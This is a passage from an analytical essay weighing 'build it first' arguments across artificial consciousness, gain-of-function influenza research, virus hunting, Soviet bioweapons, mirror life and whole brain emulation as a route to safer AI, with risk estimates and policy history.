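Solms acknowledges that nobody can observe another being's consciousness directly, so he wants other researchers to agree on a set of tests in advance. One test would resemble an experiment in which zebrafish learned to stay where they expected drugs such as cocaine or nicotine instead of food. The drugs had no nutritional value, so he concludes that the fish were seeking the feeling itself. At a meeting he attended, experts on animal and artificial consciousness voted this kind of test the most convincing.

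Agreeing on a test in advance stops sceptics from changing the criteria later, but it doesn't make the test valid for machines. An ordinary program will also keep returning to a place if its programmer rewards it for being there, whether or not the place is useful to it. The behaviour is better evidence of consciousness in a fish, because fish share much of their nervous system with people and nobody designed them to pass the test.

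Passing the tests is weaker evidence of consciousness if unconscious agents would often pass too. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an agent has a 5 per cent chance of being conscious and that a conscious agent would pass 90 per cent of the time. If an unconscious agent would pass 2 per cent of the time, a pass raises the chance that the agent is conscious to about 70 per cent. If an unconscious agent would pass 20 per cent of the time, a pass raises it to only 19 per cent. Researchers could test ordinary programs that almost everyone considers unconscious, but those results wouldn't show how often an unconscious program would pass if its makers had built it to behave like an animal with feelings.

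Companies racing to build AI can tell when a rival has overtaken them, because they can see what its models do. But two laboratories trying to build a conscious machine could argue for decades about which had succeeded first, or whether either had succeeded.

### What would the winner gain?

Solms finds it hard to see any benefit beyond the science, and says using a conscious machine for anything else sounds to him like slavery. SelfAwarePatterns doubts that such machines would be commercially useful, because few people would want a self-driving car that worried about its own survival.

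Chace suggested that the benefit could be larger, because a conscious superintelligence might be the safest kind. In his view, it would understand what people mean by pain and fear, and might feel empathy. Solms replied that humans are conscious and intelligent but still very dangerous to one another and to other animals. Chace countered that millions of strangers live peacefully together in cities, which few other animals could do. Both examples are weak evidence about a machine with a different history and different needs. Even if Chace is right, the benefit would come from making a superintelligence conscious, not from being first to make a very simple program conscious.

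Other researchers think consciousness, or features connected with it, might make AI more capable. If they are right, companies will have a reason to compete, and Solms's patent will matter more. But a patent application has to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, and patent offices publish that description. Patenting the machine would therefore release the details that Butlin and Lappas want to keep private. A patent usually lasts twenty years and applies only in the countries that grant it, and Solms generally couldn't patent ideas he had already published in his book. A patent could still deter the companies he worries about, which sell products openly, but it wouldn't stop a government laboratory or anyone working in secret.

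### Is there a race?

Research on artificial consciousness is active. Scientific American reported in 2026 that Solms's laboratory was still trying to develop a conscious AI, and Duch (2025) spoke the previous December at a world conference on artificial consciousness, the third to be held. *Towards Universal Criteria for Machine Consciousness* (2024) observes that some people see a conscious machine as "the holy grail". Such prestige could start a race, so Butlin and Lappas advise organisations not to present building a conscious machine as an exciting goal. But they say only that one can imagine laboratories or countries racing, and there is no public evidence that any group has hurried or dropped a precaution because a rival was close.

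If a race produces a conscious machine, it is more likely to be the competition between AI companies, which may create one without meaning to. Solms thinks large language models lack almost every feature that consciousness requires, but Chalmers expects their successors to gain many of the features that people say they lack. Building a simple conscious agent in Cape Town first would not slow those companies down. A reliable test could help them notice that they had made a conscious machine, but a company would have a strong commercial reason to ignore a positive result if it meant withdrawing a product.

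## Does the reasoning hold for dangerous pathogens?

Some researchers make dangerous viruses in the laboratory, or search for them in wild animals, to prepare for a natural or deliberate pandemic. If health officials and vaccine makers know which changes would let an animal virus spread between people, officials can watch for those changes and vaccine makers can start work earlier. Critics object that this research can create a virus that might never have existed otherwise, and that the virus can then escape by accident or be made by hostile people who read the research.

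The build-it-first argument usually assumes that whoever finishes first can keep a more dangerous rival from winning. That assumption is hard to apply to a pathogen. Making a virus in a careful laboratory doesn't stop the same virus from evolving on a poultry farm or a terrorist from making it later. The laboratory gains only knowledge and time, so the argument for making the virus as a protective measure depends on whether people can use them to save more lives than the work endangers.

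### The influenza experiments

By the autumn of 2011, two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. An American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to remove details from the groups' papers that could help someone copy the work. The board later changed its advice, and the journals published both papers in 2012.

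In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers agreed to pause their experiments for 60 days so that governments and the public could discuss them. They resumed about a year later, and the field then grew. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, reported that 22 virologists had announced their interest in similar work on another bird flu, H7N9, and that there were no international rules for deciding whether such projects should go ahead. By 2017, according to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, 14 laboratories were studying bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals.

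Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, judged the flu experiments by the Nuremberg Code, a statement of research ethics. Under the code, scientists may run an experiment that endangers human life only if its benefits outweigh the risk and they can't get those benefits more safely. Supporters said the main benefits would be better surveillance and vaccines, but Lipsitch and Galvani argued that safer research would do more for both. If they are right, the experiments fail the second condition even if an accident is very unlikely.

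### How likely is an accident?

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the risk that a laboratory will cause a pandemic. They used infections among workers in American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, to estimate the chance of an infection at about 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year. They assumed a 5 to 60 per cent chance that an infected worker would start a global outbreak. Multiplying the two gives a pandemic risk of roughly 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per laboratory per year.

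They thought such a pandemic could kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. *Gain-of-Function Research* quotes a summary by Daniel Rozell, in which this comes to an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that a laboratory does the work. Both ends of that range are based on the higher chance of a pandemic. With the lower chance, the range would start at 200 deaths.

Fouchier started from the same data but allowed for the special precautions in his own research, and concluded that this research would cause a pandemic once every 33 billion years. That is more than twice the age of the universe, and over three million times the interval implied by even the lower of the other two risk estimates. His laboratory may well have been safer than most. But a risk that small is believable only if the precautions almost never all fail together, and the chance that he had overlooked something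 was far greater than one in 33 billion.

The accident record gives some support to each side. American laboratories reported 639 possible releases of dangerous agents between 2004 and 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven involved infections, and none of the infected workers died or passed the disease on. But pandemic flu would spread much more easily than most of the agents those laboratories handled. SARS, which passes between people, caused outbreaks linked to laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004.

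In 2014 the White House paused federal funding for some of this research, and the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, hired the firm Gryphon Scientific to assess its risks and benefits. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) describe their firm's part in the review in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubled Gryphon's estimate to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four to cover the whole world, assuming that the United States does a quarter of the research.

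| Estimate | What it covers | Chance of a pandemic in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | Accidents at one laboratory | 0.01–0.1% |
| Fouchier | Accidents in his own research | One in 33 billion |
| Gryphon Scientific | Accidents in all American research of this kind | 0.002–0.1% |
| *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* | Accidents and misuse worldwide | 0.016–0.8% |

Gryphon's estimate implies a much lower risk for each laboratory than Lipsitch and Inglesby's, because its similar-looking range covers a whole country rather than one laboratory. If all 14 laboratories carried the risk that Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated, the worldwide chance of an accidental pandemic would be about 0.14 to 1.4 per cent a year. Gryphon's estimate, extended to the whole world and excluding misuse, is 0.008 to 0.4 per cent. Both ranges include 0.2 per cent a year, which would mean about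 a 4 per cent chance of at least one accidental pandemic in 20 years.

To justify that risk, the research would have to prevent many deaths from natural pandemics. Three flu pandemics struck in the twentieth century, which suggests a chance of about 3 per cent a year. If a laboratory pandemic has a 0.2 per cent chance each year and would be equally deadly, the research would have to prevent about 7 per cent of deaths from natural pandemics to offset the deaths it risks causing, and more if the laboratory virus were deadlier. A better vaccine could easily achieve this, but supporters would have to show that the vaccine depended on these experiments and not on safer ones.

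### The American funding ban

The government replaced the 2014 pause with a review process in 2017. In May 2025, an executive order suspended federal funding for research that might make pathogens more dangerous, and on 20 July 2026 the government issued a permanent version, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous, for example by making it spread more easily or resist treatment, and that could seriously harm society. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November, and the 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the new review system.

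Agencies can still fund research that only might have such a result, if an independent body first confirms that the ban does not cover it. Scientists who find that their work may have broken the ban must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Those who break the rules can lose access to federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* explains that the previous rules relied mainly on a list of pathogens, while the new test can apply to any agent.

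The government encourages other countries to stop too, but its ban does not depend on whether they do. A project can get a faster review for national security reasons, but the ban does not list national security as an exemption. So for this research, the United States has not accepted the argument that it must make a dangerous agent before an enemy does.

The ban has large gaps. The government says it would need new legislation to stop privately funded work, so for now it only urges institutions without federal money to follow similar procedures. The ban also does not generally prohibit designing biological agents on a computer. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will monitor the use of AI in biology instead of refusing to fund it.

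Some infectious disease experts think the ban goes too far. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), they warn that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak. The policy does allow work on essential medicines and vaccines, so the effect on preparedness will depend on how strictly reviewers read the definition.

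### Looking for viruses in the wild

Virus hunters look for viruses that already exist in nature. In October 2021 the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID) launched DEEP VZN, a $125 million programme to find animal viruses that might infect people. USAID planned to collect about 480,000 samples from wildlife over five years and identify as many as 12,000 new viruses, according to HCN's *USAID Terminates DEEP VZN Program Amid Safety Concerns and Bipartisan Criticism*. USAID argued that the work would better prepare countries to detect and stop new biological threats, according to The Star's *Virus-hunting programme shut down due to pandemic fear* (2023).

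The people collecting samples could catch a virus and carry it to a city. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was more worried about publication. He argued that the programme would give the public blueprints for pandemic viruses, and estimated that tens of thousands of people already had the skill to build a virus from its genome.

Publishing a catalogue of 12,000 viruses would give vaccine makers little idea where to start. They would need to know which few could cause a pandemic, and an attacker would want to know the same thing. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, said in U.S. Right to Know's *Could our nation's newest virus-hunting program cause the next pandemic?* that virus hunting has no practical civilian benefits and is useful only for discovering and assessing biological weapons. This is probably too strong, since a catalogue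 could help doctors trace an outbreak to its animal source, though only after people had begun to fall ill.

In December 2021, two months after DEEP VZN launched, two White House biosecurity officials, Jason Matheny and Daniel Gastfriend, privately advised USAID's head, Samantha Power, to close it. According to BMJ Group, she eventually told them that she would begin a review to make sure the agency could manage the risk. Senator James Risch held up the programme's funding because he thought USAID lacked the controls to keep dangerous viruses secure. In July 2023 the agency quietly told Senate staff that it was ending the programme.

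The programme was fairly easy to stop. A single agency ran it, and it had received only about 10 per cent of its money and did not yet have permission to begin field work, according to Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled*. Even so, USAID took about 19 months to act on the officials' advice.

### When defence looks like attack

Governments also study pathogens to defend against biological weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 allows this research. But many of the same scientists, buildings and experiments could also be used to prepare an attack, so a rival government has to guess what the work is for. If it wrongly concludes that the work is for an attack, it may start a weapons programme of its own.

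The Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme just as the United States gave up its own. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, and over the next few years the United States destroyed its biological agents and munitions in front of journalists. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the Soviet decision to build a new programme based on genetic engineering to between 1969 and 1971. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and secretly violated it for about 20 years, with by far the largest programme in the world.

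Many Soviet officials seem to have distrusted Nixon's announcement. When four of them toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, their leader complained that the visit was superficial. Scientists in the secret programme later recalled that the KGB had told them in security briefings that the Americans were still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same.

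American intelligence probably made this distrust worse. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a history by Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas, reports that the United States spread false hints in the late 1960s that it had a secret programme. The two historians call the deception "a horrendous mistake". Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the Americans were making one too, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

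Some of those who cited the American threat had reason to do so whether or not they believed in it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, wanted the Soviet Union to catch up in genetic engineering and knew that the military could pay for it. He reportedly said that the Communist Party would give nothing for ten new drugs but full support for one weapon. Zilinskas is not sure the quotation is genuine, but former weapons scientists largely agreed that Ovchinnikov was their most influential supporter. Zilinskas also thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had ended. They had little reason to say so, because military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to win money for new weapons.

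Soviet generals also saw military uses for the weapons in a war with the United States or China, so they might have wanted them even if they had believed Nixon. The archives are still closed, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas say they could not determine why the programme existed, so nobody can say how much difference the fear of a hidden American programme made. That fear was at least a useful argument for expansion, and, as in the atomic bomb project, people kept preparing for a rival programme that did not exist.

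The case also shows that one side's restraint may achieve little if the other cannot or will not verify it. The convention had no effective inspection system. In 1992, Russia promised Britain and the United States access to its military biological laboratories, but never gave it. Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia's official position has been that the Soviet work was purely defensive.

### Mirror life

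Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Mirror life would reverse both. No such organism exists, but Glickstein (2026) writes in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to create one in the next 10 to 30 years.

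Biologists at first welcomed the idea of mirror organisms, partly because they thought the organisms would be safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts how Ed Regis and George Church proposed them as a self-contained system that would not affect other life. Industry could have used them without worrying that ordinary viruses would infect them.

Researchers now fear mirror organisms for much the same reason. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, and the viruses that kill bacteria find their targets the same way, so a mirror bacterium that escaped might spread with little to stop it. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create one without convincing evidence that it would be safe, and published a 299-page technical report. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* notes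 that the lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of four scientists leading a major American project on mirror cells. Several others had also seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal but changed their minds after their own analysis, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

The scientists could still be wrong about the danger. A mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use. The news site KZ24 reports in *Опасность зеркальной жизни* that British scientific advisers also thought its reversed structure might make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. The surest way to find out would be to build one, which the scientists want to prevent.

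*Microbial Primer* describes a way to learn a lot about mirror organisms without building one. Researchers can study how natural organisms cope with mirror-image molecules, because the mismatch works the same way in both directions. Some uncertainty would remain, but the argument for building the organism in order to understand it becomes much weaker. The article also describes effective countermeasures as unlikely, so having the organism early might do little to help people defend against it.

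International discussion moved quickly after the warning. Some of the scientists who wrote the *Science* article set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which organised meetings in Manchester and at the Pasteur Institute in Paris. Specialists met again in Singapore on 28 September 2026. *Mirror life at the crossroads* reports that researchers in Japan have held their own symposia on regulation. According to KZ24, the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers warned in 2026 that the consequences of mirror life could be catastrophic, and in July RAND proposed a strategy to stop anyone, anywhere, from creating it.

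In a footnote, the U.S. government's funding policy classifies the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal agencies can't pay for it. Many international measures, such as global rules and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, were still proposals in the autumn of 2026.

People still disagree about where research should stop. Mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and most of the scientists who fear mirror organisms want that work to continue. But some tools for making larger mirror molecules could also bring a mirror cell closer. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* argues that discussion has focused on the dangers and calls for more attention to the benefits. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), the synthetic biologist John Glass says almost everyone agrees that creating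 mirror life is a very bad idea, but Ireland adds that preventing it is proving harder than people might expect.

### Why restraint came more easily for mirror life

A columnist in Mint asks why a small group of scientists could halt work on mirror life when some of the most powerful people in technology could not do the same for AI. The columnist names five conditions that made the halt possible. Researchers agreed that nobody could contain the harm, and there were few enough of them to coordinate. Companies had not invested in the dangerous capability, no country had staked its competitive position on being first, and the pioneers were willing to give up their own work.

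The columnist thinks the halt might have failed if any one of these conditions had been missing, but one success isn't enough evidence for that. The flu experiments help show which conditions mattered. Leading flu researchers also knew one another well enough to organise a pause, and companies were not racing to sell the viruses. But the researchers disagreed about the danger, had already done the first experiments, and believed that stopping would lead to more deaths. So a small community was not enough, and early agreement on the danger probably mattered more. That agreement was easier to reach in the successful halt because nobody had a result to defend.

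Researchers also gave up very little by stopping work on mirror organisms. Most of the medical benefits they hope for would come from mirror molecules, which they can still make, and any product from a mirror organism was at least a decade away. Adamala gave up a research goal, but a virologist who stopped the flu work would have given up an active programme and, in his own view, a chance to prepare for a pandemic. In the Soviet case, a powerful state wanted the weapons and could hide them, so an agreement among scientists probably would not have stopped it.

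Mint reports that the moratorium on mirror life has held so far, but nobody can build a mirror bacterium yet, so this is weak evidence of what people will do when they can. The Straits Times reports that advances in synthetic biology and AI are bringing that time closer. A profitable use for a mirror organism, or a rumour that a rival state was making one, could make restraint harder. Because of the unilateralist's curse, one capable group that underrated the danger would be enough to break the moratorium, and the American ban would not stop a group with private money.

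Earlier moratoriums in biology have also been temporary. In the 1970s, Paul Berg and other pioneers of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, paused some of their experiments and agreed on safety guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California. The research resumed under those guidelines. That approach suits a danger that laboratories can contain. But the scientists who oppose mirror life doubt that anyone could contain a mirror bacterium after it escaped, so they want the ban in place before anyone can make one.

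## Does the reasoning hold for brain emulation and other neuroscience?

Whole brain emulation means running a detailed copy of a brain's workings on a computer. Nobody can do it yet, even for a worm. Some people who feared AI wanted to speed up brain emulation because they thought a copied human would be a safer first machine intelligence than anything programmers might design. Scientists who feared mirror life, by contrast, asked everyone to stay away from it.

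These people wanted brain emulation to arrive before AI, rather than to beat careless builders of emulations. The claim that someone will build the technology anyway therefore applies to AI, and the case for hurrying depends on whether emulation can still arrive first.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the causes of a person's output, from a simulation, which only matches the output. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might copy the writer's style well, but if you asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

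### Why some people wanted emulation first

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon argued that we know relatively well what emulations would be like because they would have human values. She acknowledged the downsides of human values with a picture of marching soldiers. Operators could test an emulated person, restart them from a saved copy and give them a narrow role. They could also design many of the safety measures in advance, since an emulation would be close to a human.

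Emulated researchers could also do more safety work before a rival catches up. Salamon imagined a developer with a four-year lead and enough computing power to run emulations a thousand times faster than a person thinks. The emulations would have 4,000 years of thinking time to design safer AI.

More recent estimates of speed are much lower. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, estimates that early emulations would run at most about five times as fast as a person, because thousands of chips would have to synchronise after every tiny step. At that speed a four-year lead becomes 20 years, and a three-month lead, which is more typical of AI companies, becomes 15 months. The memo also estimates that each emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent. One per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2027 could run about 50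 of them.

Salamon didn't think emulation would be a permanent solution. If human researchers can design artificial general intelligence, emulated ones can design it faster, so the benefit depends on what safety work they do first. She was least certain that anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation needs better computers, brain imaging and models of how neurons compute, all of which also help people trying to build AI that works like a brain.

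### Bostrom's doubts

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered three possible advantages of emulation in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and doubted each, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of the book.

People understand human abilities better than those of an unfamiliar machine. But they would know much less about an emulation that someone had modified, and designers could make other kinds of AI easier to understand. Emulations might inherit human values, but one could be accurate enough to do paid work without being accurate enough to keep the values of the person it copied. Even an accurate emulation could behave badly, as humans often do. Emulation might also make superintelligence arrive more gradually, which would give people more time to respond. Bostrom wasn't sure that it would, and a gradual change could leave several powers competing for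 control.

Even if emulation went well, someone might later build other AI, which would put the world through a second dangerous transition. The second might be easier to survive, because fast emulations would be closer to the new AI in ability and their owners might have a longer lead. Bostrom concluded that emulation would probably make the first transition less dangerous, but he was unsure about the combined danger of both.

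Bostrom also wrote, in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, that efforts to build emulations "would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI" before even a crude emulation worked. Neuromorphic AI borrows from the brain's design without copying any particular brain. He considered it potentially the least safe kind. Engineers might get it working without fully understanding its mechanisms, and it would have neither the motives of a real person nor the clearer design of AI built from scratch.

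### Which branch decides the answer?

The tree below illustrates Bostrom's argument with invented numbers. "Risk" is the chance of a catastrophe, and "ordinary AI" means AI that doesn't copy the brain. The tree is based on the assumption that ordinary AI would arrive first if nobody made a special effort to promote emulation.

```
Promote brain emulation?
|
|-- No: ordinary AI arrives first             30% risk
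|
`-- Yes
    |-- 60%: ordinary AI still arrives first  30% risk
    |-- 30%: brain-inspired AI arrives first  40% risk
    `-- 10%: emulation arrives first          10% risk
        `-- other AI follows later            15% risk
```

If emulation arrives first, the chance of surviving both transitions is 76.5 per cent (90 per cent of 85 per cent), so the total risk is 23.5 per cent, 6.5 points lower than with ordinary AI. But the risk with brain-inspired AI is 10 points higher than with ordinary AI, and brain-inspired AI is three times as likely as emulation to arrive first. Promoting emulation therefore raises the overall risk from 30 to 32.4 per cent.

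| Change to the tree | Overall risk if people promote emulation |
|---|---|
| None | 32.4% |
| The later move to other AI is completely safe | 31% |
| Emulation and everything after it are completely safe | 30% |
| Brain-inspired AI is no more dangerous than ordinary AI | 29.4% |
| Brain-inspired AI has a 5% chance of arriving first, and ordinary AI 85% | 29.9% |

The answer here depends on the branch for brain-inspired AI. Even if emulation were perfectly safe, the risk would only return to its original 30 per cent. With the original risks, promoting emulation helps only if emulation is more than about 1.5 times as likely as brain-inspired AI to arrive first.

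Someone who is more pessimistic about ordinary AI could reach a different answer. If the risk from ordinary AI is 60 per cent and the risk from brain-inspired AI is 70 per cent, promoting emulation lowers the overall risk from 60 to 59.4 per cent. But this calculation keeps the risk of the later move to other AI at 15 per cent, so it assumes that emulated researchers could make that AI safe when people probably couldn't.

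### How much would the research help other AI?

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* extends the worry about brain-inspired AI to whole brain emulation. Its author thinks a true human emulation would be very helpful, but that researchers would have to build many partial ones first, such as a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron. AI developers could then use whatever worked. Solving between 5 and 95 per cent of the problems would be "quite bad", because getting some of the brain's abilities into a computer is much easier than getting all of them. Keeping the work secret until the end would require an enormous project that never leaked.

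Machine learning could make this worse. Researchers who can't measure how part of the brain works might train a network to do the same job. The resulting emulation could be capable without being human. It might behave like the original person for 30 seconds, then slowly become less like them as it learned in ways that no human brain does.

Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg, who have both worked on brain emulation, were less worried. Carboncopies Foundation's *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that they concluded emulation research may not help AI research very much. Researchers could in principle copy a brain without understanding how it thinks, just as someone can copy a computer program without being able to read it. This argument is strongest for connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, and even the author who calls emulation research harmful says connectomics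 might be an exception. A funder worried about helping AI developers could therefore fund maps but not models of learning. But a working emulation needs both, so this would only delay the help to AI developers.

The 2026 memo suggests that the effect is small at present. It estimates that $100 million spent on emulation would bring advanced AI closer by only about a day, because neuroscience now contributes little to AI progress. The benefit looks small too, as the money would save only about nine days of the work still needed to build an emulation after AGI arrived. The memo's author made many of the calculations with Anthropic's Claude and calls them rough, so they show the likely scale at best.

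### Who would control the emulations?

Salamon and Shulman's plan works best if a careful group gets emulation first and uses it to improve safety. The economist Robin Hanson expects something closer to an ordinary market. According to the reference article *Whole brain emulation*, he proposes that an uploaded person might keep making copies to do more work until a copy earned only what it cost to run. The world would become much richer, but many people would lose their jobs, and the values of the most-copied people could come to dominate. Salamon also recognised that competition could erode human values. If Hanson is right about the market, buyers would choose the most productive workers, so being careful wouldn't be enough to get a developer's emulations copied.

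This market could take a long time to appear. The memo estimates that an early emulation would cost around $40,000 an hour to run, or $8,000 for each hour of human work if it runs five times as fast as a person. That is still 40 times the cost of a senior office worker, and the memo predicts that ordinary AI will be cheaper than either.

A developer also has to decide how much to share. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that open technology would make emulation safer if people can secure the computers that run it, but may make it more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively favour open research and open-source software. Openness conflicts with a plan to build emulation first and keep control of it, and would also give AI developers easier access to anything useful. Their advice is therefore more convincing if Koene and Sandberg are right that little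 of the research would help other AI.

### How far has the field come?

Researchers have become much better at mapping brains. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first complete worm map to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work. Several teams have mapped the whole brain of an adult fruit fly. A new map, which became popular online in September 2026, covers more than 166,000 neurons in a male fly's brain and central nervous system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. The map includes the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can connect a model of the brain to a virtual body more realistically.

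A map of the connections between neurons is not enough to emulate a brain. Scientists have had a complete map of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* for nearly forty years and still can't emulate the animal faithfully. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that a map shows how many connections join two neurons but not exactly how strong each connection is, how long its signals take or how each neuron responds to them. Researchers need recordings from living brains to fill in these details and check the emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no method can yet record every spike from more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once.

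Models can still be useful with incomplete information. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a fly brain model in *Nature* that gave every neuron the same properties and scaled the strength of every connection by a single number, found by trial and error. Mineault says that even this simple model could display some basic behaviours. But he concludes that "we have not uploaded flies", and warns that most of the online demonstrations that followed the new map, such as a virtual fly playing a video game, don't run the whole way from the senses through the brain to movement.

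In March 2026 the company Eon Systems claimed it had connected a complete fruit fly brain emulation to a virtual body. It said it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years and eventually a human one. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon's brain model built on the one Shiu's team had published. Eon had not yet released the new part, the connection to the body.

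Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that the virtual body already contained instructions for walking and grooming, which the brain model merely switched on. Random signals could have produced behaviour that looked like a fly's. A better test would compare activity in the model with activity in a living fly's brain. The foundation wants brain emulation to succeed, which makes its criticism more persuasive. It also complains that the claim spread on social media before other scientists had reviewed it.

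Eon Systems is the clearest example of a group that gives advanced AI as its reason for building emulations. Its web page is titled *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*. Helping people flourish in such a world is a different aim from making the superintelligence safe. Eon lists Hanson and Sandberg among its advisers.

Eon's timetable is also much faster than other estimates. Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, guesses that if researchers first succeed with a smaller brain, a convincing mouse emulation might cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s. A human one might cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He calls these figures optimistic and says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years.

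### Could emulation still arrive first?

If Schons is right, emulation will probably arrive too late to be the first advanced AI. Schons expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. Even with help from superintelligent AI, a human emulation might take another year, because researchers would have to grow neurons, test the method on mice, and slice and scan a human brain. Scanning destroys the brain, so they couldn't go back for anything they had missed.

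The first human emulations might also be poor researchers. Most current models keep connection strengths fixed, so an emulation built that way couldn't form new memories or learn from its experiments. Letting the strengths change would require accurate rules for how they change, and small errors could alter the person's judgement or personality. According to the memo, an uploaded person might be "effectively drunk or insane". Such a copy might also be able to suffer.

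If emulation arrives late, both its benefits and its dangers in Bostrom's tree are much smaller. If a programme gives emulation and brain-inspired AI only a 1 per cent chance each of arriving first, the overall risk stays at almost exactly 30 per cent. Promoting emulation would matter more if governments paused other AI for years. But the pause would have to cover brain-inspired AI too, or emulation research could provide a way around it. The memo's author estimates about a 1 per cent chance both that emulations are useful for safety and that countries manage such a pause.

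### Enhancing people instead

Others hope to improve human brains so that people can keep up with AI. *Biological superintelligence* includes brain implants, which could "hypothetically" enhance intelligence, in its proposed solution to AI risk. Bostrom thought that improving people's biological intelligence first, for example through genetic engineering, might be the most attractive route to superintelligence. More capable people would then be in charge of building it.

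The obvious objection is that AI can improve faster than people with implants can. Implants can help a person exchange information with a computer, but the person still thinks with a biological brain, while AI developers can release a better model within months. Much of the work on implants also has a different purpose. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026), for example, concentrates on restoring communication to people who can't speak and control of their surroundings to people who can't move.

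Supporters can reply that enhanced people would only have to be better than today's researchers at making AI safe, not as capable as AI itself. Even a modest improvement might help with a problem no one has solved. This is a good reason to study enhancement if there is plenty of time. But a child born in 2027 with enhanced intelligence would probably not begin a research career until the late 2040s, about when Schons hopes to see the first human emulation.
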